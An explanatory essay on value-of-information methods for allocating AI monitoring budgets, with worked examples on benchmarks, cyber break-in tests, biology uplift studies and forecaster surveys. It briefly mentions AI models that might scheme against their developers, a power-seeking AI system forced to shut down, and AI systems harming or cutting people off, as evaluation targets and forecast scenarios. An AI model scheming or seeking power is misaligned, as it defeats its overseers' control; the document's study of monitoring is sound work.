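# Value-of-information methods for allocating AI monitoring budgets

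## What an AI monitoring budget buys

An AI indicator is a measurement repeated over time to inform a decision about AI. Test scores, surveys of specialists, accident counts and experiments on volunteers can all serve as indicators if someone might act on the results. The decision may be a company's (whether to release a model), a regulator's, or a power company's (how quickly to replace old software). Governments, foundations and AI developers pay for these measurements but cannot afford all of them, and value-of-information methods help them choose. These methods date from the 1950s and 1960s and rest on the idea that a measurement justifies its cost by improving the decisions people make after seeing it.

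### Kinds of indicator

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. One recent example is DualChem, which the data company Scale AI published in October 2026 to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Benchmarks are usually cheap to run, and a new model can have a score within days of its release.

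A dangerous-capability test measures whether a system can carry out a harmful task from start to finish. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, runs one called Zero Energy, in which a model must break into a simulated company network without human help. The network has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result reflects more capability than the public can access.

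Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience who spent eight weeks working in a real laboratory. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time. Participants were given no protocol and had to work out for themselves how to complete five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The study measured the difference in performance between the two groups, which cannot be measured by testing a model on its own.

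Expert surveys collect judgments about things that nobody can measure yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists and policy specialists and regularly asks them for new forecasts. Incident counts record past events. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, collects reports of harm or near-harm involving AI systems, many of them from the news. Its totals rise when AI does more harm, but also when journalists pay more attention.

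The indicators closest to the harm tend to arrive late. An incident count measures the harm itself after it has happened, while a benchmark gives early notice of something that may or may not lead to harm. The laboratory trial falls between the two. It came much closer to the real task than a list of biology questions can, but its results came out in February 2026 and covered models from the summer of 2025.

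### Who pays, and how much

Public institutes are the most visible buyers. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), budgeted £66 million for AISI for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years to keep current operations going. In October 2026 the finance minister added £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is half the £240 million planned for those four years.

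The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a division of the Commerce Department. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, so anyone outside government who wants the same information has to pay to produce it again. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request by the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to raise the center's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. The same budget would cut NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

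Foundations and industry bodies also pay for single studies. The laboratory trial had backing from Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, and from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Developers also spend their own money, partly because the law requires it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks.

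Institute budgets cover staff and research as well as tests, so they are a poor guide to the price of any one indicator. Zero Energy is a better guide. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. Once the network existed, a typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 in model usage. A dozen runs would cost roughly $2,000, which is trivial next to five months of specialists' time, so almost all the money is spent before the first reading. A human uplift study has a different cost structure, because each repeat needs new participants and more weeks of laboratory time.

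### From a reading to a probability

In an invented example, a hazard has a 10% chance of being present. If it is present and nobody prepares, the loss is $100 million. A $20 million precaution prevents the loss. The 10% is the prior, the probability people assign to the hazard before seeing a measurement.

Now picture 1,000 situations of this kind. The hazard is present in 100 of them and absent in 900, and a test either raises an alarm or stays silent:

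| | Hazard present | Hazard absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The test catches 80 of the 100 real hazards, so its sensitivity is 80%. It also goes off in 90 of the 900 harmless cases, so its false-alarm rate is 10%. An alarm tells an official only that the situation is one of the 170 in the top row. Of those, 80 are real hazards, so the updated probability of a hazard, called the posterior, is 80 in 170, or 47%. If the test doesn't go off, the posterior is 20 in 830, or about 2.4%.

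The 47% figure is lower than many people expect from a test this good. Harmless cases outnumber real ones nine to one, so even a small share of them produces many false alarms. The effect is stronger for rarer hazards. If the prior were 1%, the same test would give 8 real alarms and 99 false ones, and an alarm would raise the probability to only about 7.5%.

Real indicators seldom come with a set alarm threshold. A benchmark yields a score, and somebody has to decide which scores count as alarming. A lower cut-off catches more hazards but produces more false alarms, so sensitivity and false-alarm rate depend on both the test and the cut-off. Nobody has 1,000 past cases to count, so for most AI hazards these figures have to come partly from expert judgment. Mougan and colleagues use "sensitive" and "specific" for two other good properties of an evaluation, not for probabilities of an alarm.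 They call an evaluation sensitive if it registers meaningful changes in a model's performance, and specific if it is closely tied to the risk in question.

### Fund, duplicate or drop

A funder with a fixed budget can pay to develop a new indicator, pay for a second measurement of something it already measures, or stop paying for an old indicator.

Funding a new indicator is risky because it is hard to predict how long it will stay useful. According to Constantin, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did. The five months were still not wasted, because the test separated GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors. AISI also said the results supported OpenAI's view that both newer models had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

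Accidental duplication is often wasteful, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the many separate efforts to manage AI risk may repeat one another's work. But deliberately repeating a measurement can be worthwhile, at least when the first one was noisy. In the laboratory trial, only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence of tasks, so a few more successes in either group could have changed the conclusion. A funder would probably learn a good deal from a second trial. GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, so a thirteenth would probably add almost nothing.

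The usual reason to drop a test is saturation, which means that systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Zero Energy is saturated for OpenAI's two newest models if only success or failure counts, but the models still differ in speed. The older one took a median of 42.6 hours to get in, and the newer one took 15.4. The test can also still distinguish between weaker systems, for a few hundred dollars a run. An institute might sensibly stop relying on it for the strongest models and keep using it for the rest.

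Mougan and colleagues argue that no single metric can rank evaluations by how informative they are, which is a problem for any plan to score every indicator for quality and fund them in order until the money runs out. They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. HonestCyberEval shows the model the stretch of code that contains the flaw. It is cheap, and a model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but a success is only weak evidence that it could. In the terms of the table, the test should have high sensitivity and a high false-alarm rate. BountyBench is more realistic and takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers the largest range of flaws and appears to cost the most. Each test can deliver some level of information more cheaply than the other two, so the best choice depends on how much certainty the buyer needs.

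Even an agreed quality score would not account for the decision the test informs. In the invented case, the precaution costs a fifth of the loss it prevents, so it is worth taking only when the probability of the hazard is above 20%. At the prior of 10%, the official does nothing. An alarm raises the probability to 47%, and the official acts. If the precaution instead cost $50 million, half the loss, the official would need a probability above 50% to act, and an alarm would not raise it that far. The test would be as accurate as before, but spending money on it would have no benefit because the result could not change the official's decision.

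Ranking also ignores overlap. Suppose tests A and B each catch the same 80 of the 100 hazards in the table, while test C catches only 60, including the 20 that A and B miss. If we set aside false alarms, a funder who can afford two tests and buys the two highest-ranked will catch 80 hazards. Buying C and either A or B would catch all 100.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology problems solved at a computer. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in who completed the core sequence at the laboratory bench. A biosecurity official who saw only one of these results could badly overestimate or underestimate the risk. Together, they suggest that much of the difficulty lies in the hands-on work, although the comparison is loose because the studies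 set different tasks. Ranking the studies by realism would have put the laboratory trial first and might well have cut the computer study as an inferior version of it.

### Where the methods come from

Two traditions deal with this kind of choice. In decision analysis, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School worked out in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) how a manager could judge, before taking a sample, whether it would be worth its cost. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) showed how to calculate what a company should pay to learn its own costs, or a rival's bid, before it bids for a contract. The other tradition began in statistics with Dennis Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), which scored an experiment by how much uncertainty a scientist should expect it to remove, regardless of how the result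 was used. Engineers who design sensor networks face a similar problem when they have more possible locations than sensors.

The two approaches can disagree. Suppose a survey will move the probability of the hazard from 50% to either 30% or 70%. The survey is informative by Lindley's measure, but in the invented case it has no value by Howard's, because the $20 million precaution is worth its price at all three probabilities and the official will buy it whatever the survey finds.

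In *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin (2014) treat Lindley's and Howard's approaches as versions of one problem, in which someone chooses observations within a budget and receives a reward that depends on the posterior. The reward can be a drop in uncertainty, as with Lindley, or the expected payoff of the best available action, as with Howard. The paper's main example is a building with wireless temperature sensors, where every reading uses scarce energy. In such problems, people commonly pick observations one at a time, each time choosing the one with the largest immediate gain. This improves on a fixed ranking because it accounts for what the earlier picks have covered, but Krause and Guestrin point out that it does not guarantee a good result in general.

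They did find efficient and exact methods for readings that form a chain, such as hourly temperatures from a single sensor, where each reading depends directly only on its neighbours in time. For several sensors with correlated readings, they call the problem "wildly intractable". A set of AI indicators more closely resembles the correlated sensors, because benchmarks, break-in tests and uplift studies all respond to the same underlying progress in AI, and a model that does well on one will often do well on the others. Funders will therefore have to rely on approximate answers, and they need to know how far from the best choice an approximation can be.

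## How to calculate the value of one indicator

The calculation starts with the decision that the indicator will inform. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that designers of AI safety tests start the same way, by finding out who will use the result and for what, and then work back to the threats that matter, the capabilities those threats require, and the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. Its example is someone deciding whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure.

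In the invented case, the prior is 10%, the loss is $100 million and the precaution costs $20 million. Waiting has an expected loss of $10 million (10% of $100 million), which is less than the certain $20 million cost of the precaution. Without more information, the official should wait.

If a hazard has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, waiting costs *pL* on average. A precaution that costs *C* is therefore the better choice when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. This ratio is the action threshold, which is 20% here. The formula assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevented only half, the threshold would be 40%. The formula also assumes that the official cares only about average costs. An official who would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe can use a larger *L*, which lowers the threshold.

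### Perfect information

Suppose the official could learn the truth before choosing. Nine times out of ten the hazard would be absent and the official would spend nothing. The tenth time, the official would buy the precaution for $20 million. The expected cost falls from $10 million to $2 million, so perfect information is worth $8 million:

Value of perfect information = min(*C*, *pL*) − *pC*

Here "min" means the smaller of the two amounts, which is what the official expects to lose by making the better choice on present knowledge.

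*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains such figures by asking when the truth would change the decision. Learning that the hazard is absent gains the official nothing, because the official was going to wait anyway. Learning that it is present saves $80 million, and a 10% chance of that saving is worth $8 million. The paper's example is about air pollution from transport. An authority will adopt a policy only if it expects the policy to prevent more than 500 strokes a year. The model predicts that halving emissions would prevent about 375, with a plausible range of 120 to 800, so the authority would turn the policy down. More research is valuable only because the true number might be above 500, which would change that decision.

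The value of perfect information is easy to compute, and no real indicator can be worth more. In the invented case, a funder can therefore reject any indicator that costs more than $8 million without estimating its accuracy. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* uses the same shortcut for medical trials that review their data in stages. If even perfect information would not justify continuing, the researchers can stop without estimating how much they would learn from more patients.

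Many AI tests have a lower maximum value because they measure only one of the conditions for the hazard. Suppose the hazard arises only if a model can do a dangerous task, which has a 40% chance, and somebody then uses it to do harm, which has a 25% chance. The overall probability is still 10%. A perfect capability test would change the official's estimate to either 25% or zero. The official would buy the precaution 40% of the time, at an average cost of $8 million, so the test would be worth $2 million. Improving the test could not raise that figure, because the remaining uncertainty is about what people will do with the model.

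### An imperfect indicator

The test in the earlier table has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Its value takes four steps to calculate.

1. The test raises an alarm 17% of the time. The posterior is then 47%, which is above the threshold, so the official buys the precaution. This costs 17% of $20 million, or $3.4 million on average.
2. The test stays silent 83% of the time. The posterior is then 2.4%, so the official waits.
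3. Some of those silences are mistakes. In 2% of all cases the hazard is present and the test has missed it, which costs 2% of $100 million, or $2 million on average.
4. The expected loss with the test is therefore $5.4 million. Without the test it was $10 million, so the test is worth $4.6 million.

The general formula repeats this for every possible result *r*, where *p*ᵣ is the posterior after that result:

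Value of an indicator = min(*C*, *pL*) − the sum over all results of [probability of *r* × min(*C*, *p*ᵣ*L*)]

The calculation is shorter when a test either raises an alarm or stays silent, and the official would wait without the test but acts on an alarm. The value is then *ps*(*L* − *C*) − (1 − *p*)*fC*, where *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The first term is the saving from hazards caught, here $6.4 million, and the second is the money wasted on false alarms, here $1.8 million. The formula also shows how much improving the test is worth. Raising sensitivity by one percentage point adds $80,000, while lowering the false-alarm rate by one point adds $180,000, because harmless cases are so much more common than real hazards.

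An indicator's net value is its value minus its cost. If the test costs $1 million, its net value is $3.6 million. The cost and the value have to cover the same set of decisions. This matters for tests like Zero Energy, which are expensive to build and cheap to run. A test that costs $6 million to build loses money if it informs only one decision like the official's, but has a net value of $3.2 million if it informs two separate decisions before it wears out.

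*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) applies these rules to companies considering trials of AI products. The company uses the value of perfect information as an upper bound on what a trial is worth, then estimates the value of what that particular trial could teach it. If this value is less than the trial's cost, and nobody can name a separate reason to go ahead, Srivastava advises against funding it. One of the paper's invented examples is a trial of an automated refund system that runs in the background without paying anyone. The trial would show how often the system makes mistakes but not how much money it saves, so it is worth nothing to a manager who wants to know the savings. The company might still fund it to decide whether the system is safe enough for a further trial.

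### When no result would change the decision

The official acts only above 20%, so an alarm has to raise the probability at least that far. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. An alarm multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. Getting from 1/9 to 1/4 takes a ratio of 2.25, so an alarm must be at least 2.25 times as likely when the hazard is present as when it is absent. The test above has a ratio of 8. For a benchmark that yields a score, the official can use the same ratio to set the cut-off, acting on scores that are at least 2.25 times as likely with the hazard as without it.

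Suppose an indicator has a sensitivity of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, for a ratio of 2. An alarm raises the probability of the hazard from 10% to 18%, and no alarm lowers it to 7%. The official waits in both cases and still expects to lose $10 million, so the indicator is worth nothing. An official who bought the precaution at every alarm would expect to lose $10.5 million, which is more than without the indicator. Lindley's measure would still assign the indicator a positive value, because an alarm nearly doubles the probability of the hazard.

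De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove the general rule that information has positive value if and only if some possible result would make a choice that is best today no longer the best. However, a value of zero applies only to the indicator used on its own. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, give an example in which a source that could not change the decision by itself makes a second source more valuable.

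Whether a result can change the decision depends on the prior as well as the test. The next table uses the same 80% and 10% test with different priors.

| Prior | Choice without information | Value of perfect information | Value of the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Wait | $0.8 million | 0 |
| 5% | Wait | $4.0 million | $1.3 million |
| 10% | Wait | $8.0 million | $4.6 million |
| 20% | Either | $16.0 million | $11.2 million |
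| 40% | Take the precaution | $12.0 million | $4.4 million |
| 60% | Take the precaution | $8.0 million | 0 |

The test has value only for priors between about 3% and 53%. At a prior of 1%, the probability is still too low after an alarm to justify the precaution, and at 60% it is still too high without an alarm to justify waiting. If the test costs $1 million, it is worth buying only for priors between about 4.5% and 50%. Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, order a test or do neither. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives formulas for the two limits and advises testing only when the probability of disease lies between them.

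The table also shows how much the answer depends on the prior, which for many AI hazards is based on little data. If reasonable people put the prior anywhere from 5% to 20%, the value of the same test ranges from $1.3 million to $11.2 million. A funder would be wise to repeat the calculation for several priors. A test with a positive net value at all of them is a safer purchase than one with a positive net value only at the funder's preferred prior.

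### Why the first dollars may buy nothing

The weak indicator is an example of a broader result. In *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984), Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information does not improve a decision. Under those conditions, information that is useful at all must have increasing returns over some range, although people usually expect the first unit of a good to be worth the most.

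To see this in the invented case, take a test that is equally accurate whether the hazard is present or absent. At 50% accuracy it is a coin toss. As accuracy rises, the value stays at zero until about 69%, where an alarm finally becomes strong enough to act on. Every further percentage point then adds $260,000:

| Accuracy of the test | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
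| Value | 0 | 0 | $0.2 million | $2.8 million | $5.4 million | $8.0 million |

Now suppose a funder has $2 million and faces four separate hazards of this kind, and each $500,000 spent on a test adds ten percentage points to its accuracy. Dividing the money equally produces a test for every hazard, but each is only 60% accurate and worth nothing, because none of the results would lead to action. Two tests with 70% accuracy are worth $400,000 in total. Spending everything on one hazard produces a test with 90% accuracy, worth $5.4 million.

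*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001; final version published 2002) examines when the result holds. Broadly, the information must improve gradually from nothing, so that a little of it changes beliefs only a little, and a small change in beliefs must not cause a jump in the best choice. Chade and Schlee call these conditions strong and show with examples that the result can fail when either is missing.

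The best choice can jump from one option to another when the decision-maker is undecided. At a prior of exactly 20%, the official is indifferent between waiting and acting. A survey that is equally likely to move the probability to 19% or 21% is then worth $500,000, because its result determines which option is better. At a prior of 10%, a survey that moves the probability to 9% or 11% is worth nothing. De Lara and Gossner find a similar pattern in insurance. A little information about the risk is worthless to people who are clearly better off without a policy and most valuable to those who are undecided. People who are already buying cover gain slightly, because they can adjust the amount. Officials who can adjust a precaution in small steps are like these existing buyers, so weak indicators are of some use to them.

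A small amount of information can also be a small chance of learning the whole truth, as in one of Chade and Schlee's examples, and then even the smallest amount has value. For example, an indicator might catch only 1% of real hazards but go off in just 0.1% of harmless cases. It would nearly always be silent, but an alarm would raise the probability of a hazard from 10% to 53%. This indicator is worth $62,000, and doubling both rates doubles its value. A confidential channel for reporting serious incidents might work like this. A funder can therefore reasonably pay for several cheap indicators of this kind, while small amounts spent on noisy surveys or small experiments may be wasted.

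Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, objects that the result depends on how one measures an amount of information. Whitmeyer measures it by how far an experiment's outcome shifts beliefs on average, then asks which experiment makes the best use of each amount. With the best experiments, the first bit of information always has value and the returns never increase, but with the worst ones the first bit is almost always worthless. Chade and Schlee had already shown that changing the units alone does not remove the problem if small amounts of information cost money, but Whitmeyer also changes which experiments are available.

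Which side of the dispute applies to a funder depends on how much control they have over the design. A funder with a small budget who can choose the design freely should look for a measurement that will rarely raise an alarm but will be convincing when it does. A funder who can only buy more questions or participants for an ordinary study should either buy enough to reach the action threshold or spend the money elsewhere. The benefit of concentrating spending on one study is also limited. Chade and Schlee cite a proof that the gain from one more observation eventually declines when the possible situations and choices are finite in number.

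### Many users and unplanned decisions

Monitoring rarely serves only one official making one decision. A published test result may reach regulators, insurers, power companies and rival developers, and some of them will use it in ways nobody planned. A calculation for a single decision will then understate the result's value.

The remedy is to calculate the indicator's value for each decision and add up the results. The indicator with 50% sensitivity and 25% false alarms is worthless to the official, but it can help anyone whose action threshold lies between 7% and 18%. Suppose a power company faces the same 10% hazard, stands to lose $50 million, and can protect itself for $6 million. Its threshold is 12%, so it would act on an alarm, and the indicator is worth $850,000 to it. If the indicator costs $500,000, it is worth funding even though it doesn't help the official.

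Health economists do something similar when they multiply the benefit per patient by the number of patients a decision will affect. Jackson and colleagues warn that the number of patients is uncertain and recommend trying several values. With AI indicators, an analyst might also count the same loss twice. If the official's $20 million precaution would protect the power company too, the company's loss may already be part of the $100 million.

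A funder who cannot list the users has little basis for choosing between indicators, because users can disagree about which is better. The 80% and 10% test is worth $4.6 million to the official, and a more cautious test, which catches 60% of hazards and has a false-alarm rate of 2%, is worth $4.4 million. For an official whose precaution costs $50 million, the first test is worth nothing and the cautious one is worth $2.1 million. De Lara and Gossner describe a stricter standard, due to the statistician David Blackwell, under which one source ranks above another only if every possible user would like it at least as much. By that standard, both tests rank above the 50% and 25% indicator, but neither ranks above the other.

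Decisions that nobody has thought of yet have no known loss, precaution or threshold, so any value assigned to them is a guess. Unplanned uses are real, but a funder could cite them in favour of almost any indicator, so they are a poor basis for choosing between two. It is better to calculate how much these uses would have to be worth to justify the indicator's cost. If the weak indicator cost $3 million and the power company were its only known user, other uses would have to supply $2.15 million, which would take three more companies in the same position. Funders can sensibly debate whether three such companies exist, but not a general promise that the data will be useful.

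### Alarms that nobody acts on

All these figures assume that the official will act when the probability passes the threshold. If the official would ignore the alarm, the test valued at $4.6 million is worth nothing, however accurate it is. If there is a 25% chance that the official will respond, whether the alarm is true or false, the test is worth a quarter of $4.6 million, or $1.15 million.

Other priorities may override an accurate test, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists among the ways AI evaluations can fail. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a result has influenced a decision. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's written argument that its models lacked the abilities needed to scheme against their developers. According to the company's safety framework, it releases a model only after judging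 the assessment of the model's capabilities acceptable, and the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the argument. Even so, the reviewers could not establish whether the company had used the argument in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had meant it as research. If the argument played no part in the release, its value has to come from its effect on some other decision.

An official may have a reason to ignore an alarm if other people would bear most of the loss. Suppose the $20 million cost of acting comes out of the official's own budget, and the official counts only $30 million of the $100 million loss because the rest would fall on others. The official's threshold for acting then rises to 67%, so an alarm that raises the probability to 47% isn't enough. The test is worth nothing to the official, but it is worth $4.6 million to the public if somebody can get the official to use it.

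Agreeing in advance which result will trigger which action is one way to make a response more likely, and it may be a better investment than a more accurate test. With a 25% chance of a response, replacing the imperfect test with a perfect one would raise the test's value from $1.15 million to $2 million. Keeping the imperfect test but raising the chance of a response to 75% would make it worth $3.45 million.

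## Estimating an indicator's value from forecasters' judgments

The calculations so far used an invented sensitivity and false-alarm rate. For real AI hazards, such figures have to come largely from people's judgments.

A forecaster has to supply three numbers: the probability of the outcome, the probability of the indicator event, and the probability of the outcome if the event happens. The probability of the outcome if the event does not happen then follows:

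P(outcome if no event) = [P(outcome) − P(event) × P(outcome if event)] ÷ [1 − P(event)]

In the invented case, a forecaster might estimate a 10% chance of the hazard, a 17% chance of an alarm, and a 47% chance of the hazard if there is an alarm. The formula then gives about a 2.4% chance of the hazard if there is no alarm. These figures match the table of 1,000 situations, and the official can use them directly in the formula for decision value.

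A forecaster's answers can contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster gives the hazard a 10% chance, the event a 30% chance, and the hazard a 40% chance if the event happens. These answers imply a 12% chance that both occur, which is higher than the chance of the hazard alone. This is an example of the conjunction fallacy. A survey should check for it while forecasters can still revise their answers.

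### Measuring information without a decision

To calculate decision value, someone has to name a loss and a precaution. Without them, a forecaster can still work out how much an answer would reduce uncertainty. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no event with probability *p* is:

Entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is zero when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%. At the prior of 10% it is 0.47 bits. An alarm from the 80% and 10% test raises it to almost 1 bit, because 47% is close to a coin toss, but silence lowers it to 0.16. The average, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 0.31 bits. The test therefore removes 0.16 of the original 0.47 bits, or 35%. This share is the percentage of maximum:

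Percentage of maximum = (entropy now − expected entropy after the answer) ÷ entropy now

It is Lindley's measure divided by the most anyone could learn. The next table compares it with decision value for four tests from the previous section.

| Sensitivity and false-alarm rate | Share of entropy removed | Share of the value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 10% | 35% | 57.5% |
| 60% and 2% | 36% | 55.5% |
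| 50% and 25% | 4% | 0 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The two measures rank the first two tests in opposite order, although the gap is small on both. The difference between the last two matters more. By entropy, the 50% and 25% test is about twelve times as good as the one that rarely goes off. But only the test that rarely goes off is worth any money, because the official would always act on its alarm and would never act on the other test's result.

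The two measures are linked because the expected fall in entropy is a weighted sum of what an indicator would be worth to people with every possible action threshold, all facing the same loss. A person with threshold *t* has a weight proportional to 1/[*t*(1 − *t*)], so the weights are largest for people who would act on the slightest suspicion (*t* near 0) or only when almost certain (*t* near 100%). The 50% and 25% test scores 4% because it helps people with thresholds between 7% and 18%, though not the official.

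Decision value is the better measure for a funder who knows who will act, what acting will cost and what loss it is meant to prevent. Entropy is better when nobody has settled what the response would be, or when the results will go to many readers whose thresholds for acting are unknown. Entropy is also convenient for screening a long list of candidate indicators. Both measures use the same three answers from forecasters, so a funder can then calculate decision value for the indicators that remain, as long as the screening doesn't discard those that rarely raise an alarm but are convincing when they do.

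### The conditional-trees study

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute used the entropy score to rank possible warning signs of human extinction from AI by 2100. They defined extinction as a world population below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause. They held interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts on AI or on threats to humanity's survival and three superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

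Each interviewee first estimated the probability of extinction, then usually listed events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date such as 2030 and would raise that estimate a lot. The interviewee picked the best of these events, estimated the probability of extinction if it happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram that branches on whether each event happens, with a revised probability of extinction at the end of every branch.

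The team turned the events into 75 forecasting questions with precise rules for settling the answers. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical that AI will cause extinction, spent about a minute judging each question. The team then drew up a shortlist, and the same eight spent about 20 minutes on each question on it. In the end they rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

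Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten website questions. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p = .025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but chance could more easily explain that gap (p = .10).

The top score, 6.34% of the maximum, went to a scenario in which AI systems unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and experts later conclude that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat. The second-highest score, 3.55%, went to a scenario in which AI systems prevent large numbers of people from using their money, voting, moving freely or getting online by 2030. The highest-scoring website question, at 0.28%, was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that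 it had solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, which means getting an AI far more capable than people to pursue the goals people intend.

The second-placed scenario ranks that high because of one forecaster, who gave it only a 0.5% chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That is a score of 25%, while the other seven forecasters' scores average about 0.5%. Even without this scenario, the near-term interview questions have an average score of about 0.8%, roughly seven times the average for the near-term website questions.

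A bigger problem is that the website questions were a weak baseline. The team chose them for their popularity, and people often forecast a question because they care about the answer, whether or not it bears on extinction. One of the ten was about language models playing chess. The study is decent evidence that looking for informative questions works better than taking popular ones, but it doesn't show whether long interviews work better than a less laborious search. It is also little help in choosing between two interview questions, since none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

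McCaslin and colleagues regard the labour required as the method's main drawback. At 20 minutes per question, eight people need a combined 35 hours or so to answer 13 questions, not counting the interviews and question writing. They suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

They also doubt whether the forecasts are reliable. Most evidence on forecasting accuracy covers periods of up to two years, while these forecasts run for decades. There is little research on how to elicit conditional forecasts, and many participants at first gave answers that contradicted each other. When seven of the superforecasters returned months later to judge combinations of events, two had roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, and the group's average had risen from 0.25% to 0.94%.

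### When forecasters disagree

Eleven experts, most of them worried about AI, also rated questions from the shortlist. Each saw a random selection, so only four to six people answered any one question. The experts put the probability of extinction at 17% on average. The table gives the percentage of maximum for five events.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting or movement by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
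| Developers have to shut down a costly AI system that seeks power, by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts agree by 2030 that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 (website question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| No highly capable AI system with good signs of alignment exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The last event scored highest among the experts, who on average thought it would raise the risk of extinction, but the superforecasters on average thought it would lower it. The superforecasters may have reasoned that if a world has no aligned system of this kind, it probably has no system of this kind, aligned or not. The website question about human-level intelligence came third among the experts, so the finding that interviews produce better questions depends on the superforecasters' ratings.

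The experts found questions for 2050 and 2070 much more informative, with an average score of 5.9%, than those for 2030, which averaged 0.63%. The entropy score doesn't account for when an answer arrives, even though an answer in 2070 is useless to someone who has to decide in 2027.

Even the direction of an effect can be uncertain. The experts thought that the first event in the table would nearly double the risk of extinction. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary objected that such a shock might also reduce the risk by pushing governments to act. The institute replied that few experts had answered the question, and that a similar group in another of its projects expected more destructive warnings to reduce the risk. Small differences in how a question describes an event may therefore matter a great deal.

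The gap between the groups could come from differences in knowledge, forecasting skill or existing views. These explanations are hard to separate because all the experts were more worried than the superforecasters.

A funder whose advisers disagree may want an indicator that would reduce their disagreement. McCaslin and colleagues call the expected reduction the value of discrimination. They measure the disagreement between two forecasters by how much each would gain in expected accuracy by adopting the other's probability, if the other were right. They then calculate the disagreement that would remain after each possible answer, average the results using a compromise between the two forecasters' probabilities for the event, and subtract this average from the current disagreement. A negative value means the answer is expected to increase their disagreement.

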